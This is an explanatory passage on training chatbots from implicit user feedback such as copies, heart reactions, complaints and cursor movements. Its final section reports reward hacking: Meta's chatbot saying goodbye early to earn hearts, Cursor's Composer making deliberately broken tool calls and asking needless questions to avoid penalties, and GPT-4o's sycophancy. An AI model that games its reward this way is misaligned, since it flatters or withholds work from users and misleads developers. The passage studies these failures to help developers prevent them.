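The best ranker used no bias correction. Among the models trained on single results, both corrections improved predictions of what users would click, but only one improved the ranking. The other, which weighted the clicks, made the ranking worse than a random order.

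Several things could explain this result. The experts' judgments included less relevant documents of a kind that users seldom saw, Baidu's own ranking was already strong, and users' attention may depend on more than position. Experts and users may also want different things. The study shows that removing a real bias doesn't guarantee a better product. It covers only one search engine, but it used far more data than the 2016 experiment.

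### ImplicitRM

A chat window usually shows one answer at a time, so there are no positions to swap. Wang and colleagues try to learn from the log itself both how much users liked an answer and how ready they were to react. They presented their method, ImplicitRM, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts from the product

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if they liked it, and $T$ is 1 if they were inclined to act. Every answer then belongs to one of four groups, three of which look the same in the log:

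| Group | Liked | Inclined to act | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Two small networks, built on the same frozen language model, read the prompt and the answer. One estimates the probability $p$ that the user liked the answer, and the other the probability $t$ that the user was inclined to act. A copied answer certainly belongs to the positive and active group. For an uncopied answer, the probabilities of the other three groups, in the order of the table, are

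$$\frac{(1-p)\,t}{1-pt}, \qquad \frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}, \qquad \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

(The real formulas also contain a tiny constant for numerical stability.) Let $a$ be the probability that the user liked the answer, given what the log records. It is 1 for a copied answer and $p(1-t)/(1-pt)$ for an uncopied one. Let $b$ be the corresponding probability that the user was inclined to act, which is 1 or $(1-p)t/(1-pt)$. The networks minimize the averages of two losses:

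$$\text{preference: } -a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p)$$

$$\text{reaction: } -b\log t-(1-b)\log(1-t)$$

At each step, the algorithm computes $a$ and $b$ from the current networks and holds them fixed while it updates both networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from every user's true opinion. This holds because averaging the probability of liking an answer over the two outcomes, copied and not copied, gives the overall probability of liking it. The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of whether they are inclined to act.

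Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers to factual questions and 1,000 in casual conversation, and users like 60% of each:

| | Factual questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 600 | 600 |
| Users inclined to act | 50% | 5% |
| Copied | 300 | 30 |
| Liked but not copied | 300 | 570 |
| Chance that an uncopied answer was liked | 43% | 59% |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked will learn an average reward of 0.30 for the first task and 0.03 for the second. A policy trained on these rewards can't choose what people ask, but it might learn to answer a casual remark in the style of an encyclopedia, because people copy such text. With the correct $p$ and $t$, ImplicitRM counts as liked the 300 copied answers and 43% of the 700 uncopied ones in the first column, and the 30 copied answers and 59% of the 970 uncopied ones in the second. Both totals are 600, so the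 preference loss is smallest at $p = 0.6$ for both tasks.

### Results from simulated reactions

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three data sets of rated answers. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect):

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating uncopied answers as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
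| Best of 14 other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did less well on the average size of its errors, where another method, SelectMix, beat it on the first two data sets. The reward models were also used to train a seven-billion-parameter chatbot to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, 93% of its responses were safe with ImplicitRM, compared with 91% for the best alternative and 84% for the simplest method.

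The researchers simulated user reactions in these experiments instead of recording real copying. They converted explicit ratings into "liked" and "disliked", treated every liked answer as a potential copy, and then hid some of these copies at random. Every liked answer was therefore equally likely to count as copied, whatever the task. The tests show that ImplicitRM works well when much positive feedback is missing, but they don't include the difference in copying between factual and conversational answers that motivated it.

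### Telling preference from readiness to react

The theorem's condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities are correct only if $p$ and $t$ are, and the method has to learn both. In the example, users copied 30% of the factual answers, which fits $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$ as well as it fits $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$.

Training doesn't settle the matter. With $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$, an uncopied answer has a 29% chance of having been liked, so ImplicitRM counts 300 + 200 = 500 liked answers and the preference loss is smallest at 0.5, where it started. The same happens for any pair whose product equals the copying rate, since the share of liked answers comes out as

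$$pt + (1-pt)\,\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt} = pt + p - pt = p$$

The two losses are also symmetric, so the log can't be used to determine which network should represent liking and which readiness to act. If both networks started at 0.5 for every answer and could fit each task freely, they would stay equal and end at the square root of the copying rate, which is 0.55 for factual answers and 0.17 for conversation. These estimates differ by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 for the copying rates, but the true figure is 0.6 for both tasks.

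*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for when a log can separate relevance from attention in the search model. It uses a graph with a point for each condition that affects attention, such as a position, and a line between two points if the same item has appeared under both. The log determines relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines link all the points, directly or through other points. If every item has its own condition, a model can rate all items as equally relevant, attribute all differences in clicks to attention, and still predict the clicks perfectly. ImplicitRM is in much the same situation because both of its networks read the same prompt and answer.

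In a simulation where the positions formed two unconnected groups, three standard methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated only 0.58 to 0.83 with the truth. A single well-chosen swap, with enough clicks on it, raised this to at least 0.98. Real logs can be far more fragmented. Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 combinations of position and result type in TianGong-ST, a large search data set, and these fell into 2,900 unconnected groups.

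Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that similar items in different positions can replace exact repeats if the relevance model gives similar items similar scores. In an idealized simulation, this approach recovered the position effects even from a deterministic log. But their model estimates attention from position alone, whereas the kind of task a chatbot user is doing may affect both liking and copying.

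An engineer could get the missing information by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied with their answers. If 400 users replied for each task and 60% of them were satisfied, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points. Dividing the copying rates by 0.6 would give a readiness to copy of 0.5 for factual answers and 0.05 for conversation. Most of the people asked would have to reply, or the ratings would have their own selection bias.

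### What no reweighting can repair

Reweighting cannot recover reactions to something nobody saw. The correction used in search requires every relevant result to have some chance of being examined, and an answer the chatbot never wrote has none. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke weighted each result by how rarely it had appeared in a given position. This reduced the distortion caused by the old ranking when the log contained some randomness, but had no effect when it contained none.

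Reactions can also depend on things the log leaves out. Suppose a chatbot gives short answers on phones and long ones on computers, and users like 60% of both. If users copy 10% of the answers they like on phones and 40% on computers, the copying rates are 6% and 24%. Without a record of the device, long answers appear to be four times as good. Recording the device is not enough if each device always gets the same length of answer, because the effects of length and device then can't be separated. In simulations by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, the old ranker used 136 features of each result and the new model was given only 100 of them. The new model's estimates of position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the old ranking became less random.

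Even a perfectly corrected log measures only what people accept. In the email study, increasing the number of suggestions from one to six raised the acceptance rate from 10% to 19%, but the average time to write an email rose from 188 to 247 seconds, compared with 196 seconds with no suggestions. The longer list may still have been worth the time, since people edited a smaller share of the phrases they accepted (18%, down from 26%) and some valued the ideas. To find out, an engineer would have to measure the quality of the emails or ask the people who wrote them.

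## Using chat users' reactions and replies as rewards

A code editor can at least record whether a programmer inserted a suggestion. A chatbot's answer simply appears on the screen, and people who found it useful and people who gave up on it may both close the window. Developers therefore rely on substitutes for an "accept" button, and most of them can mean opposite things:

| What the user does | If the answer was good | If the answer was bad |
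|---|---|---|
| Sends another message | Builds on the answer | Tries again to get one |
| Leaves | Has what they needed | Has given up |
| Adds a thumbs-up or a heart | Approves of the answer | Is being polite or saying goodbye |
| Asks for a new version | Wants to compare two | Disliked the first |
| Rephrases the request | Has thought of something better to ask | Was misunderstood |
| Scrolls slowly to the end | Reads with interest | Searches for the relevant part |

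Users also rarely praise a response. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% returned to an earlier request with feedback, and 5% repeated a request without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

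### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on an answer and add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. A heart is a rating, so it is explicit feedback, though unprompted, and the researchers call it implicit. They preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts better predicted whether people came back. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, since people who enjoy a chatbot for any reason may both give hearts and come back.

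Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart. The researchers built a training set of a million answers in which 10% had one, and labelled all the others as negative. This treats a missing heart as dislike, the assumption that ImplicitRM tries to avoid. Because hearts are much more common in the training set than in actual use, the reward model's scores also overstate the probability of a heart. An answer with a score of 50% would have about a 0.9% chance of getting one, though the ranking of answers is unaffected.

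The reward model was good at predicting which chatbot would earn more hearts. Across ten earlier versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to maximize the score, so the test doesn't show how accurate the reward model is for chatbots trained that way.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts:

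| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain, 28%, amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers. The smaller gain, 9.7%, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

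People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Even the moderately trained one replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

But these farewells account for little of the gain. If each extra farewell was twice as likely as average to earn a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the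 helpfulness score is already high. With a weighted sum, a chatbot can make up for a less helpful answer by being more charming.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Another team at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that lets people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To get people to use it more, the team built 15 versions of the model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

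Work on each version begins with recent conversations. Paid annotators compare pairs of answers by how engaging they are, and the team fits a Bradley-Terry preference model to their choices. The team also trained five classifiers on real users' behaviour. Each predicts one reaction to an answer: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or written feedback. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the team keeps the highest-scoring ones as training examples, a method called *rejection sampling*. The team trains the model on these examples, runs a small round of DPO, and then applies reinforcement learning with the preference model's score as the reward.

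The team then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old. *Engagement breadth* measures how regularly people use the product during the week. *Engagement depth* is the average use among people who use the product at all, so it can rise when people leave. Suppose 40 people send 12 messages each and 10 people send two each, an average of 10. If the 10 light users leave, the average rises to 12, although the total falls from 500 to 480. Breadth would fall, so the team needs to read the two measures together.

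Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and also increased depth by 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. Some of the improvement came from new features. For example, version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version.

The model also became better at staying in character. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But it got worse at some other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

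### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception. Before each release, the team checks how often its reward models prefer the new version's answers to the old one's. This win rate is usually between 50% and 65% for successful versions. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on traffic from internal testers. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards kinds of answers that the reward model scored unreliably. A real improvement should have raised both win rates. The team now treats a large gap between them as a warning, aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits and engagement rose again, but the limits are based on a single failure.

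### Choosing examples instead of setting rewards

Partly because of version 12, the team decided not to use the classifiers of user reactions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Two of them, for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up, had looked promising because they ranked models much as the preference model did. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that a model could exploit:

- *Delayed feedback.* People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it leads to an answer they like. A model trained on thumbs would learn to skip the question and write a long answer.
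- *Endings.* People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. This encourages sycophancy, a problem that OpenAI had also found in ChatGPT.
- *Different kinds of use.* The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict reactions well by recognizing the activity.
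- *Earlier messages.* If a conversation has been going well, the classifier may give a high score to a poor answer.

Developers can reduce the effects of the activity and the mood by comparing answers to the same prompt, because any bonus for either then cancels out. But a classifier that gets most of its accuracy from the context has learned little about what makes one answer better than another.

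The team now uses the two promising classifiers only as additional scores in rejection sampling, which limits how far they can move the model. If the team keeps the best of four answers, for example, no answer can become more than four times as likely in one round. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. The changes from rejection sampling can still accumulate over repeated rounds, though. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four answers at each step, but over about 10,000 steps, with hearts as one of the goals.

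### Recent conversations work better

In this product, reinforcement learning improves only the next answer in a conversation that has already taken place. To test whether it matters which version of the model took part in that conversation, the team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

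In both cases, the current model writes the new answers, so these are on-policy, but the conversations leading up to them are not. A language model tends to imitate those earlier turns. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

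Reward models also go out of date. One trained on annotations up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in its most recent batch, but only 57.2% in the October batch. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%.

### Reading the next message

*Naturally occurring feedback is common, extractable and useful*, a 2024 paper by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, sorts the feedback in users' next messages into praise and four kinds of complaint. Users may rephrase their request, ask for something that was missing, point out an error, or point out an error and correct it. The researchers then trained models to favour answers that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints.

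Liu and colleagues, whose 2025 study found such feedback noisy, used the same categories. They labelled every user message in about 110 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini label the same messages. The model identified only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. They also found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for going along with a harmful request. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore weaken a model's safety training.

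They next tested whether complaints are useful for training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests, and two smaller models learned to imitate them. The table gives results for conversations from WildChat, with higher scores being better. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written for testing, and WildBench of longer requests from real users:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
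|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing the complaint did not help on WildBench because real users' requests there are already explicit, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

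### Improvements that judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend returned to the question in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which argues that complaints are useful and that the automatic judges are at fault. The researchers had two models revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticized, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints when it could see them and 70% when it could not. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%.

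Another language model then judged which revision was better, given the original request but not the complaint. In cases where only the revision written with the complaint had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The earlier study's results fit this pattern. Its reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19% of cases when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

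The test on real conversations favours a model that has read the complaint, because it counts the complaint as resolved if the revision does what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts (κ = 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they inserted known errors into good answers and simulated the complaints. Agreement was much higher (0.81), and complaints still raised the share of errors fixed, from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

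This is strong evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model correct the answer that prompted it, but it does not show that training on the corrected answers improves answers to new questions, where the model has no complaint to use.

### From complaints to preference pairs

Other researchers keep the criticized answer in the training data as an example of what to avoid. WildFeedback, a data set drawn from WildChat, pairs each criticized answer with an improved one written to suit the user's stated preferences. Jin and colleagues create similar pairs by having an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the answer, then train on them with DPO. They discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and found this filtering essential.

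Two of the paper's headline results don't come directly from real users' complaints. The best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9%, came from a reward model that ranked 64 new answers using a summary of the user's past preferences. The increase from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning tests came from simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on user dissatisfaction without a stronger model or a reward model. In WildFeedback, about 12% of conversations contain dissatisfaction and only 5% contain satisfaction. DRIFT uses the criticized answer as the rejected half of each pair, and the current model writes the preferred half after reading the complaint. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, and the process repeats.

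The researchers compared this with SPIN, which prefers answers that satisfied users to the model's own, and with IterDPO, in which the model writes both answers but sees the complaint only for the preferred one. All three started from a model trained on 491 pairs in which a revised answer had turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. The table gives scores for a seven-billion-parameter model after two rounds with similar amounts of data:

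| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| Then SPIN | 37.9 | 20.6 | 29.0 |
| Then IterDPO | 48.9 | 41.2 | 40.1 |
| Then DRIFT | 51.1 | 43.8 | 41.5 |

Using all the complaints in the data set, DRIFT scored 51.7 on WildBench, 3 points above the original model. The paper reports this gain as 6.23% of the original score. The length-adjusted win rate rose to 42.7, but the 491 pairs alone account for most of that increase.

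SPIN's poor results suggest that old answers are bad examples to imitate, even if users liked them. DRIFT's lead over IterDPO suggests that old answers are more useful as examples of what to avoid. But an older ChatGPT model wrote those answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of users' dissatisfaction from the effect of rejecting another model's style.

### Complaints that apply only once

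A user who asks for a pasta recipe may then say that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this criticism to make every recipe vegan would be worse. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to pick out complaints that should apply to everyone asking the same question, only 48% qualified. Users also want conflicting things. Of 5,000 WildChat users studied by Jin and colleagues, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred long, informative ones.

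*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts feedback by how widely it applies. Its method, SLIFT, splits each user's reply into separate points and compares them with the original request. A point that every valid answer would have to satisfy, such as the correction of a factual error, should change the model's general behaviour. An optional refinement, such as a request for an analogy from cooking, should affect the model's answers only where it fits. The method ignores everything else, including unrelated requests. In a sample of 15,000 real replies, one model classified 19% of the points as corrections, 43% as refinements and 38% as containing nothing to learn.

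SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same language model. One learns from the corrections and writes the answer. The other reads that answer and either suggests a refinement or leaves it alone. SLIFT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 3.8 points and its AlpacaEval score by 2.5, while its general knowledge stayed the same. Examples of when to leave an answer alone were especially important, because without them the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, well below that of the original model.

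The same study gives a reason to be cautious about simulated users. It counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback on 97% of tasks and real users on 50%.

### Cursor and eye movements

Users who say nothing still move the mouse, and Chang and colleagues' model used these movements to predict preferences. The researchers recorded 1,336 interactions between 59 Mechanical Turk workers and various chatbots. Their website logged the workers' cursor position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second.

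The cursor was most informative for long answers, because people had to move it into the text box to scroll. It then showed roughly how far they had read, and people tended to read further in answers they liked. The researchers used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO. The table gives the average improvement on a ten-point scale, according to GPT-4.1 mini:

| Source of preferences | Accuracy of prediction | Improvement after training |
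|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | | 0.11 |

Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but the trained models worse, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. Surprisingly, mouse movements worked better than the workers' stated preferences. This may be partly because the predictions included a confidence level, which the training method could use, and the stated preferences did not.

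The results are preliminary because 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, and the check by human raters covered only 30 questions and one model. The method can't score an answer until someone has read it, so each round of training needs new recordings. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use such tracking without people's consent.

### What separates successes from failures

Many of the failures have a common cause, which is that the user was reacting to something other than the quality of the answer. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured how much damage this does over time. A small language model made 30 purchases a day, or tried to, in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that some judge had accepted as successful. The table shows how well its purchases matched the requests after 14 days, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged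 over several runs:

| Who judged the attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

These simulated users commented plainly on the result or said nothing. Kongsilp then made them more realistic, so that some were polite about failures, and used a separate model to interpret their reactions. In three of five runs, that model interpreted messages like "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as praise. After one night of training on one to three such failures, the shopping model bought almost nothing. Its further failures brought more polite thanks, and from then on nearly every attempt it learned from was a failure.

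A stricter version accepted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of five runs then stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 because the accepted examples were accurate but too few. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final score.

Even when reactions are interpreted correctly, rewards based on them can be wrong if users don't know whether they got what they wanted. In a customer-service test where simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had really completed their request, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Chatbot users who ask factual questions often can't tell whether the answer is correct either.

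It also matters whether developers check the results against something other than the reaction they are training on. Meta's live test of the chatbots trained on hearts measured hearts, so the most heavily trained one came out best, and the fall in helpfulness appeared only in a separate score. For Meta's social chatbot, the reward came mainly from annotators and the live test measured engagement, so the team discovered that version 12 was worse despite its high score. But engagement was also the product's goal. If a version had kept people chatting in ways they later regretted, the test would have counted it as an improvement.

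## How models learn to game user feedback

When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, the chatbot began saying goodbye too early, because people often add a heart as they leave. Any reward that only approximates what people want allows this kind of reward hacking. Developers can easily miss it, because a model often improves before it gets worse.

### Why more training can make answers worse

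Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan. The chatbot can explain the plan's main flaw, give a vague answer or praise the plan:

| Answer | Starting probability | True value to the user | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Vague | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Praise | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The measured reward is 0.6 times the true value, plus a bonus of 0.4 for praise, which users like more than it helps them. (The probabilities and true values come from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026); the business plan and the size of the bonus are made up.)

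As in RLHF, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty, so the model moves further towards whatever scores well:

| $\beta$ | Explains the flaw | Vague | Praise | Average measured reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
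| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces vague answers with clear ones, so the measured reward and the true value both rise. Once few vague answers are left, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace clear answers with praise. The true value then falls well below where it started while the measured reward keeps rising, a pattern called *over-optimization*. An engineer who tested the reward on the starting model's answers would have had little warning, because praise is so rare in those answers that the reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.82.

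An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline, because the damage depends on which outputs its errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output, which leaves their ranking unchanged. In the business-plan example, a bonus below 0.3 would leave the clear answer with the highest reward, so further optimization would keep helping.

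*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a decline of this kind in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the measured reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a much simpler flaw. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model kept apologizing until training collapsed.

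### How much optimization the data can support

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the true reward first grows with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and later declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

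$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, letting the model move further can't raise this ceiling, and the model may start to exploit the reward model's errors.

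Because the logarithm grows slowly, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data's part of the ceiling by only 37% when $p = 1$. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$. Growth proportional to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to $M$ fitted much worse. They did not test human preferences or language models trained by reinforcement learning.

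A company with millions of users can collect far more than 300,000 reactions, but the theory assumes that people's choices are noisy versions of what they value. If users consistently overrate praise, more data will only help the reward model learn the bonus for praise more precisely. Fresh feedback on the trained model's own outputs is more useful because it includes answers that used to be rare. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, though each round helps less than the last.

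### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files and runs commands by making *tool calls*, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

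Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average. A broken call gets the example discarded, which earns 0, so it does better than a real attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor's Tab model also earns 0 for showing nothing, but the engineers intended that, and a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, while one who has asked an agent to fix something still needs it fixed.

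A model can learn to make broken tool calls even when its developers discard every example that contains one. This likely happens because each recorded failure lowers the probability of the valid calls that led to it, which shifts some probability to broken calls, and no training example shifts it back. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

In a second hack, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Some of these questions are useful, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But under this reward function, asking never became worse than editing, so the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the change while monitoring the model and adjusted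 the reward.

In A/B tests, live training improved Composer 1.5 on all three measures that Cursor reports:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These gains are encouraging but hard to evaluate, since Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are also for live training as a whole, so we can't tell how much the two fixes contributed. If the first measure is the share of edits that survive, a model could raise it by avoiding difficult edits, as Composer had learned to do. Engineers would have to check how often the model edits at all.

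Cursor's five-hour cycle is partly a defence against gaming. Jackson and colleagues say that training on outputs from older versions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data records how users react to the current version, so a behaviour that has begun to annoy them can start losing reward within hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Composer's hacks relied on missing feedback. A model can also earn plenty of positive feedback for answers that don't help people, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

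| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | The problem is clear, and OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

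The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and attempts to make better use of memory and more recent data.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.08 towards flattery. The honest answer is still 0.04 ahead after any two of the changes, but it is 0.04 behind after all three, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI similarly believes that its changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

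Before the release, OpenAI ran three kinds of checks that might have caught the problem. The results of its automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the test could miss much the same flaws as the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

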